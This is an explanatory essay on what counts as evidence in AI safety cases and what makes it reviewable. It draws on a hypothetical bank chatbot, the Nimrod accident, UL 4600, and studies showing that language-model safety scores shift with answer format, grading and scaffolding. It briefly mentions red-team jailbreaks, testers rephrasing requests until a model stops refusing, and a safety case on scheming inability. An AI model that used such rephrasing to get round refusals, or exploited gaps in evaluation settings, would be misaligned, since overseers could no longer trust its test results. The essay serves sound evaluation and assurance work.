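# What can count as evidence in an AI safety case, and what makes it reviewable

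## What is a safety case, and what does evidence do in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, usually to persuade a regulator or senior manager to approve an activity. Since 2024, some developers of advanced AI models have adopted this practice or a similar one.

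Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explains the wording of a similar definition. It includes "acceptably" because absolute safety is impossible, so the writer has to compare the risk with some notion of what is tolerable. This can be a specific number. For example, an illustrative sketch for an AI system in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The definition includes the setting because almost anything can be dangerous in some settings, even a house brick, which is Kelly's example.

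The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", so an argument that only its author can follow does not qualify. The ministry also distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it. The evidence may be stored in several archives.

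### Where the idea came from

For most of industrial history, a company showed that its plant was safe by following rules about how to build it. British nuclear operators began to write safety cases after the Windscale reactor accident in 1957, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal requirement to 1965. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people, and the inquiry that followed. According to Kelly, the operators and designers involved in Piper Alpha and in the Clapham rail crash of the same year knew about safety, and standards existed, but they had failed to demonstrate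 that they had thought about safety systematically. The new regulations required them to demonstrate this, and safety cases spread through defence, rail and aviation.

Rules are public and fairly easy to check, whereas someone has to judge each safety case on its merits, and a bad one may be accepted. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for the riskiest AI systems, concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. They argue that because nobody can yet write a list of measures that reliably makes an advanced model safe, it is better to let developers choose their methods and make them justify the choice.

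The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, adopted the defence definition in 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* announced a programme of "sketches", trial arguments for models more capable than any that then existed, and acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for such models. For weaker models, a developer could simply argue that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer must argue from safeguards or from the model's own dispositions, which requires different evidence.

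Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Anthropic previously required an "affirmative case" about the risk that a sufficiently capable model would pursue its own goals. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy around published Risk Reports, and the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules on external review of those reports.

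Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety professions, think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In those professions, engineers start a safety case at the design stage and keep using it until the system is scrapped. AI developers mostly use theirs to argue, at release, that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is one check among many. If they are right, a developer who starts the case at release may also lack evidence, because nobody kept records of earlier decisions.

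### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a bank puts a language model behind the chat window on its website, to answer customers' questions about their accounts. Before switching it on, the bank wants to be able to assert this:

> In the website chat, the model does not disclose account data to anyone except the account holder.

That is a claim, a statement that is true or false and needs support. It is too broad to test all at once, so the bank divides it.

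- **Sub-claim A:** until a customer has passed the identity check, the model cannot read any account data.
- **Sub-claim B:** after the check, the model discloses data from that customer's account only.

The bank puts a database log under A and a test report under B. The log covers a month's trial and records every request the model made for account data, along with the database's response. The report covers 2,000 conversations in which testers signed in as customers and tried to get data about other people's accounts. Both are artifacts, concrete items that someone can store and inspect. An artifact becomes evidence when the bank uses it, together with the finding it records, to support a particular claim.

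The argument is the reasoning that joins these pieces. Every moment of a chat falls either before the identity check or after it, so if A and B are both true, there seems to be no moment when the wrong person could receive account data. This upper step is meant to work like a proof, in which the claim follows if the sub-claims are true. The lower steps, from evidence to sub-claims, cannot work that way, because a month without a leak makes A likely but does not rule out a later leak. Some specialists want all the uncertainty in a safety case confined to these lower steps, so that a reviewer knows where judgement is needed and where logic is enough.

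Many writers set out a safety case in prose, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety engineers, recommends diagrams because prose full of cross-references is hard to follow and two readers can come away with different arguments. Two notations are common. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. It draws claims as "goals" and links them to "solutions", which are references to evidence, through "strategies", which give the reasons for dividing a goal in a particular way. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, uses separate kinds of node for claims, arguments and evidence.

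### Who writes it, who reviews it, who decides

The organisation that makes or runs the system writes the case. In Britain, every nuclear site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the regulator's inspectors assess it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) leaves the format to the licensee, but inspectors expect a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Military projects in the UK need a safety case report at several milestones, including the first trials with users, the start of production and entry into service. Buhl and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker receives the result. Throughout, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the case argues convincingly that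 it is safe.

For AI, the whole sequence can take place inside one company. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process in which a model goes on general release only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves its safety case. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the AI Security Institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a red team between the writer and the decision-maker that attacks the argument and sends it back if it fails. The post adds that after release, when someone publishes a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), the incident team can consult the safety case to see whether the existing safeguards already allow for it.

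In the bank, the team that built the chat assistant would write the case, someone outside that team would review it, and the risk committee would decide whether to switch the model on. The reviewer's independence matters because the team wants to launch, and people who want to launch tend to read a clean test report as good news. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as the reasons for bringing in outsiders.

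### Defeaters

The reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The reviewer tries to find ways the argument might fail, much as an engineer looks for hazards in a machine.

The bank's safety case could fail in several ways. If one tester got the model to read out a stranger's balance, sub-claim B is false as it stands. If the testers worked on the March version of the model and the bank means to release the June version, the test report may be accurate but describe the wrong system. And a thief with a stolen password will pass the identity check, so A and B can both be true while the model gives the account holder's data to someone else. In that case the fault is in the step from A and B to the conclusion, which looked like a proof but depended on the unstated assumption that only the account holder can pass the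 check.

Each of these needs a different repair. The bank can rerun the tests on the June version. It can add a third sub-claim about the strength of the identity check, with its own evidence. Or it can narrow the top claim to "anyone who has not passed the identity check for that account", which is easier to defend but promises the customer less. It may not leave out the awkward result. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises changing the argument or the claim until it holds with the counter-evidence included. A vague worry that the model "might still leak somehow" is different because it identifies no specific problem for the bank to address.

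A search that finds no defeaters is a kind of evidence, and it needs its own support. The AI Security Institute argues that a red team's failure to break a safeguard counts as evidence only if there is reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. For example, two thousand conversations in which the safeguard held are weak evidence if the testers gave up at the first refusal.

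### Why a document proves nothing by itself

Suppose the bank's safety case has only the words "see test report" under sub-claim B. The report is sixty pages long and contains response times, customer ratings, the share of questions the model answered correctly, and a table of the 2,000 attempts to extract other people's data. The model did not reveal a balance, a transaction or an address in any of these attempts, but in eleven of them it confirmed that a named person had an account at the bank.

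Whether the report supports the sub-claim depends on whether the existence of an account counts as account data, which nobody has settled. The writer may have had the zero in mind, while a reviewer could just as reasonably focus on the eleven. The report can serve as evidence for B only once the bank writes down that "account data" means balances, transactions and addresses, that the model revealed none of these in 2,000 attempts, and that this is the finding it relies on for B. The reviewer can then dispute these statements, and she may well argue that for some customers the existence of an account is the most sensitive fact of all.

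Real safety cases often leave out the argument. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of them, often found hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. "Evidence without argument is unexplained," he wrote, adding that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

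The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, lists background factors including a history of fuel leaks that had not caused alarm and a safety case that the Ministry of Defence outsourced in 2004–05, which produced a large amount of paperwork.

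Feakins and colleagues see the same gap in AI work. In one published sketch, evidence is attached to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. When an artifact's relevance is not obvious, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests adding an "evidence assertion" that states what the writer is claiming from it. Other specialists use the term "evidence incorporation" for the explicit step from a recorded finding to the claim it supports.

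Anyone who wants to rely on an artifact in a safety case must therefore determine what a developer may cite to support a given claim, and what the developer must record about the artifact so that a competent outsider can check both the finding and how it bears on the claim.

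## Which kinds of artifact can count as evidence?

Almost any artifact can be evidence for something, and safety engineering has no general rule about which ones a safety case may cite. Some of the difficulty comes from the word "evidence" itself. Definitions of a safety case usually make evidence the basis of the argument, but Graydon and Holloway (2015) observed in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass* that few widely cited works define it. Going by the examples in those works, "evidence" can mean a process for finding something out, the information it produces, or a document.

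The bank's test report involves all three. The process was the testing, the information is the finding that the model revealed no balance, transaction or address, and the document is the sixty-page file. Each can go wrong separately. The file may accurately record a test that was too easy, or the testing may have been excellent but someone pasted figures from an earlier run into the results table. A reviewer who hears only that "the evidence for sub-claim B is the test report" may confirm that the report exists and has the right signatures, and believe she has checked the evidence when she has checked only the document. She needs the transcripts to check the finding, and she can't judge the process without knowing who the testers were and what they tried.

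Graydon and Holloway also noticed that a writer could replace any item of evidence with more argument. Instead of citing the test report, the bank could argue that the testers were skilled, that they tried what a thief would try and that the transcripts are complete. Each of those claims would need support, which the bank could again replace with more argument. General theories of argument give no clear guidance on where to stop. The law has its own practical rules for this, and Graydon and Holloway wanted something similar for safety arguments, so they proposed a model of how to cite evidence and a matching addition to Goal Structuring Notation. Eight years later, in the NASA memorandum *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) still found no commonly accepted meaning of "evidence" in any field, except possibly law.

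Without a rule, the next best guide is a record of what people have cited.

### What engineers have cited

*Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety* (2013), by Nair, de la Vara and two colleagues, lists 49 types of safety evidence, each mentioned in at least two papers. The list draws on 171 papers about aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill people. The researchers selected these papers from 2,200 search results in five publishers' databases and from safety conferences and journals. They define evidence broadly, as any information or artifact that contributes to confidence in the safe operation of a system.

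The main division is between product information and process information. Product information describes the system, and includes its requirements, design, code, hazard analysis and test results. Process information describes how people made the system, and includes development plans, work records and staff competence. In the bank, the test report is product information, while the test plan and the testers' qualifications are process information. Nair and de la Vara report general agreement in the literature that a safety case needs both.

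The most common types of evidence concern what could go wrong. Descriptions of the causes of hazards appear in 88 of the 171 papers (52%), and the results of risk analysis also appear in 52%. Descriptions of hazards appear in 43%, and descriptions of possible accidents in 34%. Designs and requirements come next, at 21% each. The rarest type, at 1%, is the communication plan, which sets out how a project will keep its staff informed and involved. Object code and the results of system tests, normal-range tests and non-operational tests each appear in 2%.

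These figures make testing look less important than it is. The classification divides test results into thirteen types, so each type looks rare, while it groups the work on hazards into only a handful. Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), in *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, checked the first results by adding 47 studies, most of them from Google Scholar, for a total of 218. The results changed little, as the same 49 types covered the larger set, causes of hazards were still the most common type, with 111 papers (51%), and communication plans were still the least common, with two. Simulation results appeared in 25 papers (11%).

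In the larger review, only six papers (3%) mention a specification of the test cases as evidence, and only eight (4%) mention a statement of assumptions and conditions, which describes the environment engineers designed the system to work in. These low counts should worry a reviewer because a test result is hard to interpret without the specification or the statement.

The counts measure what academics wrote about, which may differ from what companies submit to regulators. In the 2013 review, 70% of the papers had no validation, whether in real projects, with data from real projects, or through practitioners' opinions. Nair and de la Vara could not tell whether researchers had neglected the rarely mentioned types or whether those types gave practitioners no trouble. In both reviews, the problem that papers raised most often was how to determine systematically what information a given field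 and standard require as evidence, so experts in older industries had not settled this question either.

### Seven families of evidence for AI

To list hazards and their causes, engineers need to know what a system is supposed to do and be able to work out how it might fail. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a new classification.

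The researchers searched four digital libraries, which returned 1,235 papers, and followed up the references of papers they already considered relevant. They then rated 123 candidates on eleven questions about relevance, method and clarity, and dropped the 11 that averaged below 2 out of 5, leaving 112. Several of these are not about AI systems but were kept because they set out general principles of safety argument. The list closed in August 2025, so it omits later papers.

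Lee and colleagues sort the evidence into seven families. For six of them, they also name the qualities a writer should consider. The last column lists these qualities, reworded as checks for a reviewer.

| Family | Typical artifact | Question it can answer | What a reviewer must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Red-team report, stress-test results, user study | How does the system behave under test conditions? | Whether the data represent real use, whether someone else could repeat the procedure, and which operating contexts the tests covered |
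| Comparative benchmarking | Scores for the system and for a human or an older system on the same tasks | Is the system at least as safe as the alternative? | Whether the comparison is fair, whether both sides faced an equivalent evaluation, and whether the difference is statistically significant |
| Model-based risk analysis | Probability model of how harm could arise, or the output of many simulated runs with varied inputs | How likely is harm, if the assumptions hold? | Whether the assumptions are visible, whether real data informed the model, and how far the answer moves when the inputs change |
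| Expert-derived | Record of a structured expert survey, tabletop exercise or forecast | What do qualified people expect where data are missing? | Whether the experts have varied backgrounds, and whether the record shows their reasoning, uncertainty and disagreement |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof, output of a program that checks every state of a model | Does a precisely stated property always hold? | Whether the proof is sound, whether the tools are trustworthy, and whether the verified model matches the real system |
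| Operational and field data | Usage logs, reports of changes in performance, audit trails | Do the safeguards still work in real use? | Whether the data are recent and authentic, and which version of the system produced them |
| Mechanistic | Analysis that traces an output to features inside the model | Why does the system behave this way? | Lee and colleagues name no specific checks, only general ones such as independence, coverage and reproducibility |

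The families overlap on purpose. For instance, a proof about one component belongs under both formal verification and mechanistic evidence. Some families are used much more than others. In the paper's mapping, about forty studies explicitly rely on empirical evidence and six on mechanistic evidence.

A reviewer cannot tell from an artifact's family alone whether it supports the claim. Suppose the bank finds that its telephone staff disclose the wrong customer's data in three of every 10,000 calls, and that the model does so in one of every 10,000 chats. This comparative evidence refutes sub-claim B, that the model never makes such a disclosure, but it would support the weaker claim that the chat is at least as safe as the telephone. For sub-claim A, which concerns what the model can read before the identity check, the bank might do better with formal verification. A proof that the access-control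 code refuses every request from an unchecked customer covers cases that never came up in a month of logs, provided the bank runs the code it proved correct.

This classification has no separate family for the analysis of hazards and their causes, which was the most common evidence in the older reviews. It also has none for development plans or staff qualifications, although approval records and audit trails come under operational data. These gaps fit the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases tend to start at release. A developer who used the seven families as a checklist could overlook work done before release.

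### What AI safety cases leave unstated

Lee and colleagues found that the cases and templates in the 112 studies they examined most often make a conditional claim and support it with empirical evidence. Red-team reports, stress tests and audit records are common forms of evidence. But many of the cases do not specify how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence is, what it covers, or what it is linked to.

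For the bank's test report, independence concerns whether the people who built the chat assistant also tested it. Coverage is the range of requests the testers tried, and recency depends on the date of the tests and the version of the model. The report is reproducible if another team could run the same attempts and compare the results. Linkage means that a reader can trace the report to the claim it supports, and the claim back to the report. All of this would fit on one page, and the bank's staff would already know most of it, which may be why people forget to write it down.

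The review found that safety cases claiming a system is "no worse than" another often omit whether anyone has shown the other system to be safe, or how much worse would be too much. It also found that at most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release, so most give readers no way to tell when a model update has made the evidence out of date.

Lee and colleagues describe the missing quality information only with the word "many" and give no count. Their material is also mostly journal articles, preprints and conference papers, and a company's internal safety case may record more than a published template. But a template with no place for the version number or the testers' identity is likely to produce safety cases that omit them.

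### A standard that lists topics

The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) publishes UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It lists the topics a safety case must address and lets the developer choose the evidence. UL states that the standard sets no performance criteria, pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable level of risk.

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) describes a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. The idea for the standard came out of a meeting in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompt elements run to hundreds of pages and include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre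 treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Phil Koopman, the engineer who led the technical work, called them the "Did you think of that?" things. A developer can skip prompt elements that don't matter for its vehicle.

Skipping one can still require argument and evidence, though. The scope of the third and current edition, UL (2023), gives the example of a company that rules out driving in snow. The safety case must still cover snow, because it may start falling without warning during a trip. The company has to argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. A car stopped in a traffic lane is itself a hazard, so the company must also argue, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that location for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. The standard does not say what evidence to use, but the argument needs weather records as well as vehicle tests, and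 a developer who thought only about driving might not have collected those records.

A conforming safety case also has to consider the effects of flaws in its evidence, including inaccurate simulation models and inaccurate, incomplete or biased test data, field reports and training data.

Other standards and templates list the documents a developer should produce. Nair and colleagues describe a European railway standard that divides the evidence among several reports, such as a quality management report and a safety management report. They also describe a standard that lists the documents due at each phase of development. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, likewise lists the artifacts each stage should yield. With a fixed list, developers know from the start what to keep, and reviewers can quickly see whether anything is missing. But a developer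 can deliver every report on the list without having considered a case such as tyre treads on black asphalt. UL 4600 lets a reviewer check whether the developer considered it, but provides no threshold for judging the answer.

The Safety Critical Systems Club, the British network that produced the *Assurance Case Guidance*, has published a guide for AI in general that falls between these approaches. It sets 45 objectives, explains how each contributes to safety, and gives examples of how a developer might meet it. Users are expected to apply their own knowledge and judgement.

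Conformity with UL 4600 gives outsiders only limited evidence about a system's safety. In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts from the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report records how far the case meets the standard's requirements without disclosing the case's contents, and the developer need not show the case to anyone outside the company. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

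UL 4600's approach has nevertheless spread. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a 2026 paper from the engineering society SAE, uses it to fill gaps in two older car standards, which cover malfunctions and functional shortcomings but are not enough for highly automated driving. UL Standards & Engagement, which now maintains UL 4600, notes that the delivery company Gatik bases its safety case for driverless trucks on the standard. A proposed American law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set the kind of threshold that UL 4600 omits. It would require makers of autonomous trucks to argue in a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as ones without automated driving.

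### What calling something evidence adds

McCardel and colleagues argue that calling something evidence does not make it special, using the example of a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock can be evidence that a rock broke the window or, if the question is what scratched the floor, evidence for a different conclusion. Whether it counts as evidence also depends on background beliefs, because someone who thinks the rock was there before the window broke will not accept it as evidence about the window.

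So "this is evidence" is short for an argument, most of which the speaker has left out. It also carries an endorsement. A person who uses the word usually implies that the finding is true, that it supports the conclusion, and that the conclusion is probably right. In a safety case those are the very points a reviewer has to examine. McCardel and colleagues propose to write the argument out in four steps:

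1. State the finding as a sentence that is true or false. "The test report" is neither, whereas "the model revealed no balance in 2,000 attempts" is one or the other.
2. State the conclusion in the same way.
3. Imagine an intelligent and well-informed opponent who accepts the finding and denies the conclusion. List your own background beliefs that this opponent would have to reject.
4. Put the finding, the beliefs and the conclusion together as an argument, and add a qualifier such as "likely" or "very likely" that fits the strength of the support.

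They apply this to an aircraft hazard assessment, an example of the type of evidence that Nair and colleagues found most often. The finding is that someone carried out the assessment, and the conclusion is that the aircraft's hazards are known and adequately described. An opponent could accept the finding but deny the conclusion because the staff lacked experience, because engineers changed the design afterwards, or because pilots will not react to a fault as the assessors assumed. The argument therefore needs to state that suitable people did the work by standard methods, that the specifications they used were accurate, and that their assumptions about the crew were correct. Even then the conclusion is only very likely. It would follow necessarily if the argument added the premise that an assessment done in this way always finds every hazard, but nobody should believe that premise.

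The memorandum also warns against precise figures for the strength of evidence. One of its examples is a 2022 proposal to score each artifact from 0 to 100, from a team that included de la Vara, who co-wrote the two reviews. The objection is that such figures treat engineering as a casino, where the possible outcomes and their odds are known. Engineers often do not know what dangers exist, and a number can hide that. This reasoning seems right for a test report scored at 85, since it is hard to say what the missing 15 points represent. But it would rule out most of Lee and colleagues' model-based family if it were applied to every calculated probability of harm. A reviewer can at least change the assumptions behind those calculations and see how the result changes, which is one of the checks Lee and colleagues recommend.

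If McCardel and colleagues are right, and the argument about the rock is hard to fault, a reviewer cannot use a list of types to establish that an artifact is good evidence. A list can still help earlier, when a developer decides what to record. Nair and de la Vara warn that a supplier who does not know what the assessor will need may fail to record it, and that reconstructing it later is expensive and laborious. It may sometimes be impossible. If the bank did not save the settings of the March model, for example, it cannot repeat the March tests. The two reviews also argue for a shared vocabulary, because experts from different backgrounds use different terms and the confusion makes certification more expensive.

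A good list also helps with the third of the four steps, where the writer imagines an opponent, because many objections recur with every artifact of the same type. Citing a usage log, for example, assumes that it came from the current version of the system, and citing a proof assumes that the verified model matches the real one. The checks that Lee and colleagues attach to their families are largely assumptions of this sort, and a developer can go through them before the reviewer does. Some of the answers will call for further artifacts. Safety engineers call these backing evidence, which shows that a result is trustworthy, and distinguish them from direct evidence, which bears on the claim.

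A general list cannot cover assumptions specific to one test. For example, if each of the bank's testers had only one session, the result depends on assuming that a thief won't come back a hundred times and use what he learned in earlier chats. An outsider who knew how the sessions worked would object at once, but the testers may never have thought that detail worth writing down.

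## Why does unrecorded local knowledge undermine a review?

Local knowledge consists of facts that a reader needs to interpret an artifact and that its makers know but have not written down, such as the number of sessions each tester had. Every developer has some. In a set of lecture slides, Kelly (2011) motivates safety cases partly by noting that developers know more about their products than regulators do. The bank's reviewer doesn't need most of what the staff know about the chat assistant. A missing fact is a problem only if it would change what she concludes from the test report.

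Some of the missing facts are settings, such as which version of the model the testers used, what standing instructions it had, and how a script later searched the 2,000 transcripts for leaked data. If the script searched only for balances written as digits, it missed any that the model spelled out in words. These details are all on file, but nobody copied them into the report.

Assumptions about use are harder to record, because the people who make them may not notice them. The bank's testers, for example, typed every message by hand, as customers do, but a thief might use a program that sends thousands of messages an hour.

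Unrecorded knowledge can also include the pass mark. The team decided that confirming an account exists does not count as disclosing account data. It may have decided this before the tests, or only after seeing the eleven conversations in which the model confirmed that an account existed. A reviewer should be more suspicious in the second case, but could not tell from the finished report which had happened.

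Finally, some local knowledge is know-how. An experienced tester may sense from the wording of a refusal that the model will comply if she rephrases her request, but be unable to explain how she knows. Testers can write down settings and pass marks in a few minutes, but they may not be able to write down this kind of skill at all.

### What goes wrong in the review

Suppose a second team repeats the bank's test and finds four leaks. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether the model is less safe than the bank believed or the second team ran a different test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points out that when scores depend on how testers administer a test, the meaning of "replication" changes. The reviewer may also want to reinterpret a result without repeating the test. If she thinks the existence of an account should count as account data,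 she can recount the leaks from the transcripts, but not from a table of totals.

As Nair and de la Vara warned, reconstructing the missing details later is expensive. They describe two further consequences when a supplier and an assessor have not agreed in advance on the evidence. The assessor may struggle to gain enough confidence in the system, even if the supplier has done good work. The supplier, not knowing how the assessor will judge the evidence, may also put great effort into items that hardly matter and too little into the critical ones. For example, the bank's team might spend a week improving its charts of response times when the reviewer wanted to know how the script searched for balances. Nair and de la Vara take these points from earlier papers and do not estimate the cost, but they suggest a cheap remedy, which is for the two sides to agree on what the evidence will contain,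 how the supplier will organise it and how the assessor will judge it.

Unrecorded local knowledge also keeps reviewers from checking the developer's reading of an ambiguous result. The bank's staff may regard the eleven conversations as harmless because they remember that in each one the tester had already told the model that the person was a customer, and the model only repeated it. They may be right, but a reviewer who does not know this can only accept their reading on trust or reject it without good reason. Undefined terms cause the same problem, and outside reviewers found some in a safety case from Google DeepMind.

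The developer can lose the knowledge as well. Suppose a year later the bank lets customers upload documents to the chat. Whoever updates the safety case needs to know that the original tests covered only typed messages. If the person who knew this has left, the developer's own staff are in much the same position as an outside reviewer. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many existing safety cases leave their context and assumptions implicit, so working out the impact of a change takes a good deal of "detective work".

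Practitioners recognise some of these problems. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people with between six and 25 years of experience in fields such as cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. The participants then rated the importance of seven challenges from 1 to 5. Managing change came second. They said the safety case did not keep up with the software because companies had not made it part of the ordinary development process. Incomplete information came last, though still above 3. This is weak evidence that missing facts are a lesser problem, because only two of the nine were assessors and the question was about the difficulty of gathering information to write a safety case. A writer who already knows a fact has no difficulty gathering it, and may not notice that it is missing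 from the page.

### The Nimrod safety case

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and then a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 fire, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary.

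The Nimrod Review found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the task was to find documents showing that the aircraft was safe, and that nobody was looking for gaps.

Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was still safe only if it had not changed in any way that mattered. But the manufacturer had added an air-conditioning system fed by hot ducts in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. The inquiry concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and that the hot ducting had ignited it. Much of the flying record therefore predated the refuelling equipment, which was the probable source of the fuel. A writer who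 had set out the record as evidence would have had to say what it showed. The assumption that the aircraft had not changed in any important way was never written into the argument, so nobody had to defend it.

The writers also lacked facts that were common knowledge at the airfield. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by Britain's regulator of military flying, the Military Aviation Authority, lists several errors in the safety case. It described the duct that ignited the fuel as carrying hot air only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used the duct throughout flights. It estimated that fuel couplings would leak once in a million flying hours, but there had been 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 the fleet was having one a fortnight. It also listed a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire began, but there was none. Haddon-Cave said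 in a 2017 speech that none of the operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. In this case the crews and mechanics had the local knowledge, so even the writers could not have supplied it.

When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard, H73, was both Open and Unclassified. The review's executive summary states that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way, and that for many of them it had only vaguely recommended further work. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". The day after the review came out, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its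 own procedures, and apologised.

Better records would have prevented only part of this, because a record helps only if the reviewer reads it and is willing to ask about it. The gaps could have been found in the manufacturer's own reports, but the project team did not read these carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

### How far a score moves with its settings

A visitor to RAF Kinloss could have asked a crew member when the hot duct was in use. The settings used to produce a language model's test score are often less visible, and small changes to them can alter the score substantially.

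Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to five models with and without a list of answers to choose from. Without the list, the models scored 4.8 percentage points better on a test of social bias and 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But they scored 9.2 points worse on a control test of general knowledge. Gringras reports that a model can go from 90% to 99% on the bias test when the options are removed. If a developer had required 95%, that model would fail with the options and pass without them. If the safety case gave only the test's name and the score, a reviewer could not tell which format the developer had used.

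The method of grading changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, whereas another language model judged the free answers, so the gap reflects both differences. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement and not to any change in the models' underlying safety. A reviewer therefore has to know both the format and the grading method to interpret the score. The grading method alone can also change a finding. If Gringras had replaced the language model with a simple program that recognises refusals by keywords, he would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

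His main experiment tested scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model in use, sends it prompts and may divide a task among several calls to it. He gave four safety tests to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points each. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate call of the model and merges the replies. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in fourteen. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, which in effect turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Unless someone inspected these intermediate messages, even the testers would not know that this crucial setting had changed.

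The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8, so a reviewer could not correct for the scaffold by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with other tools. His tests cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so they do not show how far scores for dangerous abilities would move. Because he registered his plan publicly before the experiment, readers can find a mistake that only he would otherwise have known about. The plan included questions that he thought measured sycophancy. He later realised that they measured recall of facts, added a proper sycophancy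 test and kept the original questions as a control.

Other studies found effects of very different sizes. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied the instructions around otherwise identical tasks and found that sensitivity ranged from near zero to large enough to dominate the average score. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, cites a swing of up to 76 points for an older model, Llama 2, after subtle formatting changes. That result comes from tests of ability, and the survey treats it as a reason to check whether safety tests are similarly sensitive, not as proof that they are.

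A smaller effect appears in *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on models that generate text by gradually refining it instead of writing it word by word. The researchers changed only the markers that tell a model where to put its code in a set of short programming tasks. Among models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters, scores rose by 0.2 to 6.2 points, and the paper describes the overall effect as modest. But it changed one conclusion. When one model's training was doubled, its score fell by a point with the original markers but rose by 1.6 points with the new ones.

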